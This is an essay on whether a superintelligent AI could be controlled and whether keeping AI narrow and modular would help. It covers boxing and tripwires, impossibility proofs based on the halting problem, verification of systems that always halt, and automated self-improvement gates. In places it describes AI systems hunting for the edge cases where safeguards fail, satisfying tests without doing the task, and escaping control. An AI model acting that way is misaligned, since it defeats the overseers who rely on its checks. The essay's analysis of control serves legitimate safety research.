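# Can a superintelligent AI be controlled, and would keeping AI systems narrow and separate make it safer?

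## What control means, and what it means to keep AI narrow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each AI program did one such task. In recent years developers have built systems that do many of them, and the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that would outdo people at nearly all of them. AI safety is the study of how such systems could cause serious harm and what might prevent it.

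"Control" here means people's ability to determine what an AI system does, including stopping it or changing it. Researchers have asked whether people could control an AI far more capable than they are, and several authors argue that they could not. Researchers have also asked whether people could avoid the danger by building only systems that are each competent in a single domain, and by preventing those systems from joining into something with general abilities. Anyone who thinks control is impossible has a reason to hope that separate, limited systems would be enough.

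### Narrow, general and superintelligent systems

A narrow AI system is competent in only one domain, though it may be very strong there. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A much simpler example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but he considers the tic-tac-toe program controllable in every sense because a person can verify its source code.

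AlphaFold's behaviour comes from a neural network, whose numerical settings emerge from training, and no programmer can read those settings the way one reads the rules of tic-tac-toe. People feel safe with AlphaFold because all it does is take in a protein's sequence and output a shape. So a narrow system can be safe even when its inner workings are opaque, which is much of the appeal of narrow AI.

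Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the closest existing systems. In 2025, a table on the website Keep The Future Human, which hosts an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, listed OpenAI's o3 model with added tools as a possible case of partial AGI, at least for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. It listed no example of full AGI. Models have become much stronger since.

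The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. No system meets this definition yet. A program that beat everyone at chess, protein folding and mathematics would still not qualify if people were better at most other things.

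Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be a single machine, a network of computers or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they accomplish things no individual could, they are not intellects and do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A collection of narrow systems falls somewhere between the network and the community. It resembles the scientific community if the systems exchange results slowly, through reports that people read, and starts to resemble a single machine if they exchange results in milliseconds. Patchwork AGI is general intelligence that arises from many less-than-general systems working together, and a module is a narrow system considered as a possible part of a patchwork AGI.

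### Autonomy, generality and capability

Calling an AI "advanced" conflates three properties that a system can have to different degrees. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing each step, generality is the breadth of tasks it can take on, and capability is how well it performs them. AlphaFold and robotic lawnmowers each have only one of these to a high degree, and neither is difficult to control. AlphaFold is very capable in its one field but has almost no generality and no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is quite autonomous, since it can cross a garden all afternoon unsupervised, but it does only one job, which isn't hard.

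Even two of the properties together may be tolerable. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and highly capable. It could injure people, but its skills would not help it resist its owners or gather resources, so the risk of a lasting loss of control is negligible. An "oracle", which answers questions on any subject and does nothing else, is general and capable but not autonomous. A system with all three properties is the hardest to control, because it could form a plan in any field and carry it out well without anyone's approval. Proposals for Tool AI would prevent that combination.

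The scheme is useful but not exact. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses four properties: autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings). The paper applies them to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT 3.5 on its own, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools. Comparing the last two is useful because a developer can give a language model more autonomy and efficacy by connecting it to tools, without changing the model.

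The same paper notes that the field has no standard measure of autonomy and proposes a five-level scale. A system at the lowest level can carry out a single automated task, one at the next level can do a range of tasks, and one at the highest level can do every task without oversight. But the range of tasks a system can do is a measure of its generality. If a careful scale mixes autonomy with generality, a law against systems "high" in all three properties would have to draw its lines somewhat arbitrarily. This is more a practical difficulty for regulators than an objection to the idea, because the extreme cases remain easy to tell apart.

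### Limiting abilities or shaping aims

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats control as a version of the principal-agent problem from economics. An employer wants an employee to act in the employer's interest, but the employee has interests too, and a developer is in the same position with an AI. Bostrom sorts the possible remedies into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it "wants", meaning here the outcomes its behaviour tends towards.

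Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, set out the methods in each class. Capability control covers these four:

- Boxing: restricting the system's physical and informational channels to the outside world.
- Stunting: running it on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data.
- Tripwires: triggers that shut the system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.
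- Incentives: making the system depend on a reward that people control.

Motivation selection is more varied. Developers could program ethical principles directly, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, or teach the system to behave within certain constraints (which Bostrom calls "domesticity"). They could give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than its developers can write ("indirect normativity"). Or they could start with something already benign, such as a human brain, and add AI to it.

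Capability control tends to make an AI less useful. An AI in a box must interact with the world to be useful, so complete isolation would mean giving up its benefits. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that small interactions are hard to eliminate and that a strong AI may infer a great deal from little information. Motivation selection leaves the AI's abilities intact, so safety depends entirely on its aims. Alfonseca and colleagues retell the case of a superintelligence tasked with maximising happiness, which might find it efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

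John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains that in Bostrom's view people would have to put either kind of method in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over them.

Keeping AI narrow is an unusual form of capability control. Boxing and stunting hold back a superintelligence that already exists, whereas building narrow systems is meant to prevent one from existing. A box therefore has to withstand something smarter than the people who built it, while a rule against connecting a chemistry model to a planning model has to withstand engineers and customers who would find the connection useful. The rule may be easier to maintain, although there are many such people and they have money. *Superintelligence 13* also warns that while careful developers restrain their AI, someone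 less careful may build an unrestrained one that overtakes it. This risk applies to both boxes and narrow systems.

### Four ways to respond to an order

Yampolskiy instead classifies control by how a system treats what people tell it. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, the system applies some common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that they are probably looking for a restroom, and pulls over at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops without being told to, at a gym, because the system judges that the passenger could benefit from a workout.

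From the highway example to the gym example, the passenger's words count for less and the system's judgement for more. In a shorter essay for Daily Philosophy, *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that an AI that does exactly as people say will sometimes do something dangerous, because people are fallible, while an AI that decides for them leaves them at its mercy. The intermediate options, implicit and aligned control, trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

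This seems right as a claim about guarantees, but it is less convincing as a reason to call the problem unsolvable, since most passengers would be content with a car that pulls onto the shoulder. Yampolskiy answers that the stakes are different, and that where the existence of humanity is at risk, "there is no such thing as partial safety." Much of his case depends on that standard, so someone who would accept a very small risk in return for large benefits can agree with most of his reasoning and still reject the conclusion.

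The four kinds also describe only how a system interprets an order, not whether people can overrule the system when the interpretation is wrong. A passenger with a working brake pedal has some control even over the car that drives to the gym. Without the pedal, delegated control gives the passenger no control, as Yampolskiy accepts when he writes that the AI is in control in this case.

People disagree about whether control is possible partly because they mean different things by the word. Yampolskiy collected dozens of published definitions of the control problem. Some require only that an AI do "the right thing", while another requires that systems of any intelligence remain "strictly under human control". A benevolent superintelligence that ignored every order would meet the first requirement but not the second.

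### Modules with people between them

The idea of dividing AI into parts for safety owes much to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, looked for ways to use superintelligent problem-solving without creating a dangerous agent, by combining specialised problem-solvers into capable systems. *Intelligence modules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes his related suggestion to separate an AI into clearly designated pieces, such as one to estimate probabilities, one to model the outside world and one to understand language. The strictest form of separation adds a human relay, in which every message between modules passes through a person, who can read it, question it or hold it back. People could still combine the modules' results, at the speed of human reading, and no general system could form without somebody having a chance to notice. Aguirre's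 essay on Keep The Future Human allows more combination. He favours composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the parts work together, even though the whole would be both highly general and highly capable.

All of these arrangements need parts that are narrow, and a part can have a narrow job without being narrow itself. *Intelligence modules* gives the example of a language parser made of a general intelligence plus a motivation to understand language, which would parse sentences perfectly well.

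Current models are far from narrow. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company reported that the model led on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, across software engineering, knowledge work, vision and scientific research. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI report on the launch, adds cybersecurity and spatial reasoning to the list and says the model can run several subordinate agents in parallel. Newer versions have followed. Such a model is still a general system even if a firm uses it only to sort invoices.

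### What each kind of evidence can establish

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who noticed that people use "impossible" in two senses. It can mean that someone has proved a thing impossible, given certain axioms, or that "I can't see any way to do that." This distinction is relevant to all claims in this area.

Only mathematical proof supports the stronger sense. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Such a proof is certain given its assumptions, but whether it applies to real machines depends on how well those assumptions describe them. Informal arguments can address more questions, but with less certainty. They can show which premises a person must reject to avoid a conclusion, but the person may still reject them. Yampolskiy surveyed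 writings by people who think AI is controllable and by people who think it is uncontrollable, and found no proofs and little rigour on either side.

A design proposal can show that an arrangement is coherent and what it would require of the people who run it, but finding out whether it would work takes experiments. Experiments are the best evidence about existing models because they measure what particular systems do under particular conditions. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence because nobody has a superintelligent system to test, so results must be extrapolated from much weaker ones.

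Observing deployed systems shows what developers build and which safeguards keep working once people use them. It can reveal that separation is breaking down in practice, but not how well a strict rule of separation would hold if nobody has tried one. Finally, economic analysis estimates how much useful work a restriction would sacrifice, who would bear the loss, and how strongly competitors would be tempted to ignore the restriction. These estimates are much more useful for predicting whether anyone would keep to a design than for judging whether it is safe.

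## Mathematical proofs that control cannot be guaranteed

Most attempts to prove that people could not control a superintelligence are based on a single theorem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. It concerns whether a given program will ever finish running.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number runs forever. Often nobody can tell by looking whether a program will finish. For example, a simple program could check each even number above two and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for more than 250 years.

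The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether the program will finish. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why by comparing the algorithm to a library catalogue that lists, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue says. If it lists a sequel, she retires, and if it lists none, she writes one, so no entry for her book can be right. Similarly, anyone who had a perfect halting checker could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

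Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The halting problem is undecidable, even though people often settle individual cases.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Under Rice's theorem, "Does this program ever print the letter X?" is undecidable, and so is "Does this program ever give a harmful answer?" The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting them.

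### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues turn the halting problem into a theorem about containment, which means preventing a system from acting on the world whenever its action would do harm. They begin by granting the designers a great deal. Suppose someone has written down exactly what counts as harm, in a form that a computer can use. The designers then need two functions:

- *Harm(R, D)* takes a program R and its input D. It returns "true" if running R on D would harm people, and "false" otherwise.
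- *Control(R, D)* calls *Harm*. It blocks the program if the answer is "true" and lets it run if the answer is "false".

Everything depends on *Harm*. To show that nobody can write it, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a third program, *HaltHarm*, which takes any program T and any input I. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. If that run ends, *HaltHarm* goes on to a routine called *HarmHumans*, which harms people and takes a finite time. The argument then goes as follows:

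1. Running T on I cannot hurt anyone, because T is sealed off. So *HaltHarm* hurts people only if it reaches *HarmHumans*.
2. It reaches *HarmHumans* only if T finishes.
3. So *Harm*, applied to *HaltHarm*, returns "true" exactly when T finishes.
4. T and I could be any program and any input, so *Harm* would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so *Harm* cannot exist.

This theorem is about programs in general, and applying it to superintelligence requires a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program, that its input (the state of the world) could contain any such program, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine in every situation. To support the assumption, they quote Turing's remark that even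 a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal computer.

### What the theorem leaves open

That remark exposes a weakness in the argument. If a person with a pencil can simulate any program, so can a laptop, but being able to run any program is different from being disposed to run whatever program turns up and then hurt someone. For example, a program that simulates any computation it receives and then discards the result is universal. A one-line proof shows that it is harmless on every input, because it never uses any harmful operation the programming language may include.

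Alfonseca and colleagues partly accept the comparison with ordinary machines. They note that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones with confidence. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. That doubt is fair, but the theorem adds little to it because it applies to phone software too. They acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

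The theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular design is safe. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a direct reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that works for every case. Busy beavers illustrate the difference. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all those with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. For any fixed number of states some algorithm can, but the algorithms have to become more complex without limit as the number of states grows. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had identified busy beavers only for machines with up to four states. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that if such tiny machines are this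 hard to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder. But busy beavers are extreme cases by definition, and developers can choose designs that are easy to analyse, if those designs are useful enough.

Alfonseca and colleagues allow that an approximate checker could, in the best case, have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. Developers can also choose which kind of error the checker makes. *Control* has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one, but a checker that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe has an easier task. It never lets a harmful program through, and its only mistakes are refusals to run harmless ones. At the extreme, a checker could block everything. Perfect safety is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it means losing some useful work, and the theorem does not show how much.

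*Control* also has to decide before the program starts. A supervisor who watched *HaltHarm* as it ran could let T run for any length of time and cut the power when the program reached *HarmHumans*. This is easy only because the proof puts all the harm into one labelled instruction. Real harm might come from a hundred ordinary-looking emails, and a supervisor would have to recognise it. The proof assumes that the supervisor can do this, which may be the hardest part in practice.

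Fox also objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a machine outputs, while containment depends partly on how it computes. Two machines can give identical answers even though one of them writes a secret into its memory halfway through and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns outputs alone, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. He considers the question open under his broader definition, though he expects containment to be undecidable there too.

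Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers prove programs correct, a practice called formal verification, but set it aside because it works only for restricted kinds of program, such as train scheduling. To help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, they argue, a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input. This is a claim about which machines would be useful, and they offer no proof of it. Much of Yampolskiy's wider case for uncontrollability depends on a similar claim.

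### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should stop trying to determine whether an arbitrary AI is safe. They propose instead that developers start with a small set of components they have proved safe and combine them only through operations proved to preserve safety. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to what a program does, and whether a system uses only approved parts and operations depends on its text.

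Halting is their main example of a property that survives combination. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations for each input, so it always halts. Stacking more layers makes it slower but doesn't prevent it from halting.

A system that always halts can, in principle, be tested completely. Melo and colleagues suppose that developers have a "judge function", which takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L of them, and a verifier can run the system on each and apply the judge function to the result. Safety, as defined by the judge function, is therefore decidable. Melo and colleagues note that this guarantees only an answer, which may be that the system is unsafe.

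Checking every possible input can take a very long time. Ten characters of plain text come to 80 bits, which makes about 1.2 × 10^24 possible inputs. Checking them all would take about 14 days at 10^18 inputs a second, or about 38 million years at a billion a second. Adding an eleventh character would raise the time at the faster rate to almost ten years, and people routinely give language models thousands of characters. The faster rate is itself optimistic, since each check requires running the whole model once and the judge once. Melo and colleagues describe 2^80 as tractable compared with something like 2^1,000,000, but they are referring to how long a system might run, not to the number of inputs.

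A verifier can do better than trying every input, because many networks behave linearly within each region of their input space and can be checked region by region. But Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether a policy (a rule from inputs to outputs) is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, one bad input is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but showing that it is safe can be as hard as showing that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. The proof turns any such formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. Computer scientists widely expect that no algorithm solves all problems of this kind quickly, which is a reason to think that no verification method will be quick in every case.

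Yao extends the result to verifiers who tolerate some errors, but only for tolerances below the smallest error rate that a faulty policy could have. A policy that meets such a tolerance makes no errors at all. If a policy takes 80-bit inputs, all equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of 2^-80. Yao argues that powerful systems would need error rates of about one in a billion, and that even then a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days. Yao says the theorem covers that tolerance, but for 80-bit inputs it is about 10^15 times too large, and the gap grows as inputs get longer. A tester who ran three billion random trials without a failure could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a billion, provided the trials resembled real use.

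In reply to this sort of testing, Yao argues that a capable system with the wrong aims would seek out the edge cases where its safeguards fail, which would make every deployment a worst case. This is a good reason to distrust random trials, but it is an informal argument about how AI would behave, and the theorem does not support it.

Yao also claims that safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost never find them. This seems wrong as a general claim. If a network's harmful output is switched off by a wide margin, it stays off when the parameters change slightly, so the safe settings have some volume. Yao's own simulation drew 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 0.372% of them had a hazard rate under 1%. Such policies were rare, but if they had zero volume, the sample would have contained none.

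Melo and colleagues avoid exhaustive checking by running the judge on each output as the system produces it, rather than testing every input in advance. If an output fails, the system returns a harmless substitute that has already passed. This adds one check per output, and no output can be returned without passing. A trivial example is an image classifier whose score should be a probability but sometimes comes out above one. Adding a final step that caps the score at one permanently fixes the problem.

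Anything more ambitious requires someone to write the judge. A judge for chemistry advice would have to recognise every dangerous answer, including answers that are dangerous because of what the reader does next. Melo and colleagues concede that writing the judge is the main difficulty, and their guarantee is only as reliable as the judge.

### When verified parts call one another

A guarantee that holds for each part of a system can also fail when the parts form a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the surrounding software ordinarily stops it after a fixed number of pieces. An AI agent adds an outer loop that feeds the model's output, along with the results of any tools it has used, back in as its next input. Melo and colleagues point out that every call to the model may halt while the agent runs forever. Some developers deliberately lengthen the inner loop. In one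 technique for reasoning models, the software blocks the output that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues.

Modules that call one another form this kind of loop. Suppose one module only reads a symbol from a list, replaces it according to a fixed table and moves one place along. It is easy to verify that this module always finishes. Suppose a second module only stores the list and sends it back. Together, with enough storage, they form a Turing machine, which can carry out any computation. The halting problem therefore applies to the pair, even though each module is very simple.

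Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that any fixed set of interacting programs can be translated into a single program with the same behaviour. Any question that is undecidable for single programs is therefore also undecidable for groups of modules that exchange messages freely.

The judge function is also weakened, because a filter that checks one output at a time could approve a shopping list, an address and a timetable without detecting the plan they form together.

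Melo and colleagues propose a counter that limits the total number of steps the whole system may take, so that it is again guaranteed to halt. Some designers of bounded multi-agent systems impose limits of this kind, and a human relay would impose a rough one, since people can read only so many messages a day. Melo and colleagues also suggest that a system should end in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, so that specialists can examine each of them. Even with the counter, developers would have to rewrite the judge to assess the whole exchange.

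They also offer a softer alternative, a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. This seems much less secure because it works only if the system pursues the reward minus the penalty. That assumes what they were trying to verify, that a system pursues the goal its developers gave it.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody can fully control a group of AI agents, and that a central orchestrator would be one more agent. They propose letting agents with different aims check one another. To explore this, they ran ten debates on ethical questions among language models, with some participants instructed to be contrary. Open models changed their positions far more often than proprietary ones. These results are evidence of how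 easily today's models sway one another, but they cannot confirm a claim about undecidability, and they fall well short of showing that a mixture of aims would keep people safe.

### Systems that keep changing

The arguments so far assume that the system under test stays the same. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that Melo and colleagues are wrong to assume this, because an AGI would rewrite itself.

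His reply to them uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is any finite collection of objects with relations between them. The theorem is closely related to the halting problem, because the full record of a computation that ends is a finite structure, and for any program one can write a logical description that only such a record would fit. An algorithm that could always tell whether some finite structure fits a description would therefore solve the halting problem.

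Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't remove the difficulty. A verifier can check one finite machine, but no verifier can establish that a safety property holds on every possible finite machine. He adds that even one machine may be too large to check in practice. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, but by his figure there are around 10^44, too many for anyone to go through.

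Developers who want to certify one product do not need a guarantee about every possible machine, and he concedes that the question is decidable for a single machine. It is also decidable for all machines up to a fixed maximum size, because there are finitely many of them. His reply works only if the system could turn into any machine, with no limit on size.

He models self-rewriting as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time on a property of the program's successor. From this he derives what he calls the safety–generality dichotomy, which holds that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, and that such a system is narrow rather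 than general.

This claim is too strong. A heating controller might revise its schedule every night using the day's data, but pass each target temperature through a limiter that keeps it between 15 and 25 degrees. An engineer can certify once and for all that the controller will never set a target of 40, even if its behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem may not apply to a system that can change itself only in ways drawn from a fixed, permitted set, though he notes that such a system loses some ability to improve.

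The theorem also does not quite match the dichotomy. The dichotomy is about someone who knows that the present version is safe and wants to know whether the next one will be. In the theorem, the difficulty may lie entirely in finding out whether the present version is safe. In his own example, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule of change cuts it down so that it can answer only for the input zero. The next version is therefore never safe, and predicting the outcome is trivial. A different rule can repair the claim by making the next version's safety depend on an endless search through the present version's answers. But the repaired claim is only that, for some kinds of self-modification, no certifier works.

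Gumbau Mezquita next considers using one AI to supervise another. If the supervisor is weaker than the AI, it examines only part of the AI's behaviour, and one can always construct an AI that behaves well in that part and badly elsewhere. A supervisor strong enough to examine everything is also an AGI and needs its own supervisor, so however many supervisors are added, nobody has certified the last one.

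The regress depends on the assumption that every supervisor also rewrites itself, but developers could keep the supervisors fixed. A supervisor also doesn't always need to understand everything an AI might do. It could require a proof that each action is safe, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and objects that the AI could not then take safe actions whose proofs were too long. That would make the AI less useful but not less safe.

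His dichotomy is easy to misread as a proof that narrow AI is safe, because he defines "narrow" by a system's logic. A narrow system works within a mathematical theory so weak that an algorithm can settle every question in it, such as the theory of addition and multiplication on the real numbers. A general system can express the arithmetic of whole numbers, which is enough for the halting problem to arise.

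Engineers, by contrast, call a system narrow when it is competent in only one domain. A program that proves theorems about whole numbers is narrow in their sense and general in his. The typesetting program TeX only lays out pages, but it is Turing-complete, so somebody can write a document for which no algorithm can determine in advance whether TeX will ever finish it. Conversely, a language model with fixed settings and a limit on its output always halts and its behaviour never changes, so it meets the dichotomy's condition for a lasting certificate. Nobody would call it narrow for that reason, since it can discuss law, medicine and poetry. The dichotomy therefore does not show that a module restricted to chemistry can be certified, or that a frozen general model cannot.

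### Automated gates for self-improvement

The main theorems of Moser and colleagues concern an arrangement that AI developers already use. An AI system proposes a change to itself, such as new code or a new prompt, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. The gate might be a set of tests or another model that reviews the change.

A gate is "sound" if it accepts only genuine improvements, and "complete" if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate that always returns a verdict can be both. For any gate, they construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it. The argument has the same structure as the earlier example of the author in the library. Moser and colleagues checked the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

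Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The theorem establishes that every gate fails on some candidate, and their construction goes further by producing such a candidate for any given gate. This is a mathematical version of a problem developers see in practice, when a system learns to satisfy its tests instead of doing the task. The researchers also consider an easier job, in which the gate only has to find one improvement whenever the proposals include one, not classify every candidate. The gate may also read the code that generates the proposals. Rice's theorem does not cover this job, but they prove that it is impossible too, because the generator can include a candidate that reacts to the gate's choice.

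The theorem also applies to gates that use randomness. If a gate tosses coins and is right at least two times in three, an ordinary program can work through every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would always be right, which the theorem shows is impossible. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to build a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists.

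Limits on time and on the number of proposals do help. If the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and gives each a fixed time, it can test them all and find an improvement whenever there is one, as measured within that time. A candidate that tried the library trick would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time allowed for any one candidate, so it would run out of time and score nothing.

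The guarantee covers only what the gate measures. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise the measured score while making the system worse. In their example, a program solves ten tasks, but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so its true score is ten and its measured score is zero. The first update speeds up one task and abandons another, which raises the measured score to one and lowers the true score to nine. After five such updates, both scores are five. The gate correctly accepted each update because the measured score rose, but the system lost half its ability. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

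Their proof also allows for a gate that is sound but not complete. Such a gate could require proof that a change is an improvement before accepting it. It would never accept a bad change, but it would miss infinitely many good ones. This trade-off may be acceptable to someone whose main concern is safety, but it would be less attractive to a company whose competitors accept changes without proof.

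Moser and colleagues say their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a computable procedure. Fox gives reason to doubt this exemption. He argues that everything in the physical world computes only what a Turing machine could compute. If he is right and people are physical systems, a reviewer who always gives a verdict by the end of the day is subject to the same limit as a machine, and some possible update would fool that reviewer. But an AI would have to predict the reviewer's verdict to construct such an update deliberately.

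## Informal arguments and expert judgement about control

In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from people, because he expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities before long. He did not rely on the theorem he had proved, which is behind most of the impossibility proofs. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) mentions his prediction in its report on how warnings from inside the AI industry had revived an old debate. Most people who doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence still reason as Turing did, from what it would be like to deal with something much smarter than people.

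### Full control and the burden of proof

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of his paper, asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". His argument that it cannot runs roughly as follows:

1. To control an AI fully, people must be able to explain its decisions, predict its actions and verify that it works as intended.
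2. They cannot fully do any of these things with an AI much smarter than they are.
3. If people give the orders anyway, some of the orders will be mistaken or malicious.
4. If the AI makes the decisions instead, people are no longer in control.
5. So no arrangement gives people both control and safety.

Chess illustrates the claim about predicting smarter systems. Anyone who could always predict a chess program's next move could play as well as the program, so weaker players cannot always do this. But they can predict that it will make only legal moves and will probably win. Safety depends mostly on broad predictions like these, such as that a system will never copy itself to another computer. People can predict that a chess program will play legally because someone built the rules into it, but nobody knows how to build an equally firm rule against harm into a superintelligence. This is a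 serious problem, but it does not follow simply from the system being smarter than people.

A complete account of why a large neural network gave an answer would be too long for anyone to follow, but a shorter, incomplete one can still be useful. Doctors leave things out when they explain a prescription, and patients can use the explanation to decide whether to take the drug.

The third and fourth premises restate the dilemma behind the four kinds of control. Yampolskiy also considers merging people with AI, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the combined system eventually removes. He is right that people give bad orders. But if control requires ruling out bad orders, nobody has solved the control problem for cars, since drivers make mistakes and occasionally run people over on purpose. Societies restrict who may drive, make cars safer, and accept the accidents that remain.

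Yampolskiy, who rejects partial safety where human existence is at stake, concludes that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, not completely safe AI. This is a weaker claim than that AI is uncontrollable, and how much weaker depends on the size of the remaining risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance over a century would be about 10%. At 1 in 100,000 a year, it would be about 0.1%. Neither is complete safety, but most people would regard them very differently, and we can't tell from his argument which is closer to the truth.

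Yampolskiy also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would cover the easier cases. This makes sense when looking for a solution, but if control is impossible in the hardest case, it may still be possible in easier ones. For example, people might be able to control a very capable system that cannot rewrite itself. He leaves most of the easier cases for future work.

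One argument he quotes applies even if developers have proved a particular AI program safe. Someone could copy the program, remove its safeguards, and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it. That version would then be out of control. This is hard to dispute if the program runs on ordinary computers. But if it needs a data centre that only a few companies or governments can afford, they can guard both the program and the hardware. The conclusion therefore depends on how much a dangerous AI costs to run.

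Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible. He argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. This description of computer science is doubtful, since researchers spent decades looking for a fast way to factor large numbers without knowing whether one existed. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who sees the failures so far as weak evidence that the problem is impossible.

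Anyone who claims that control is impossible needs to prove it. But the lack of such a proof is not good evidence that a superintelligence will be safe, and anyone who wants to build one needs to give everyone else that evidence. Yampolskiy's argument supports requiring developers to show that their systems will be safe much better than it supports the conclusion that a controllable superintelligence cannot exist.

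The optimistic statements Yampolskiy quotes do not meet that demand. The researcher Tobias Baumann put the probability of successful alignment (roughly, AI that does what its operators intend) at about 80%, partly because developers are free to choose an AI's structure and goals. Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about the problem if humanity had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing. Yampolskiy fairly describes these statements as personal opinions. Yudkowsky's is still informative because he is one of the best-known pessimists, and his pessimism evidently comes from the shortage of time and second chances.

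### Too many possible futures to test

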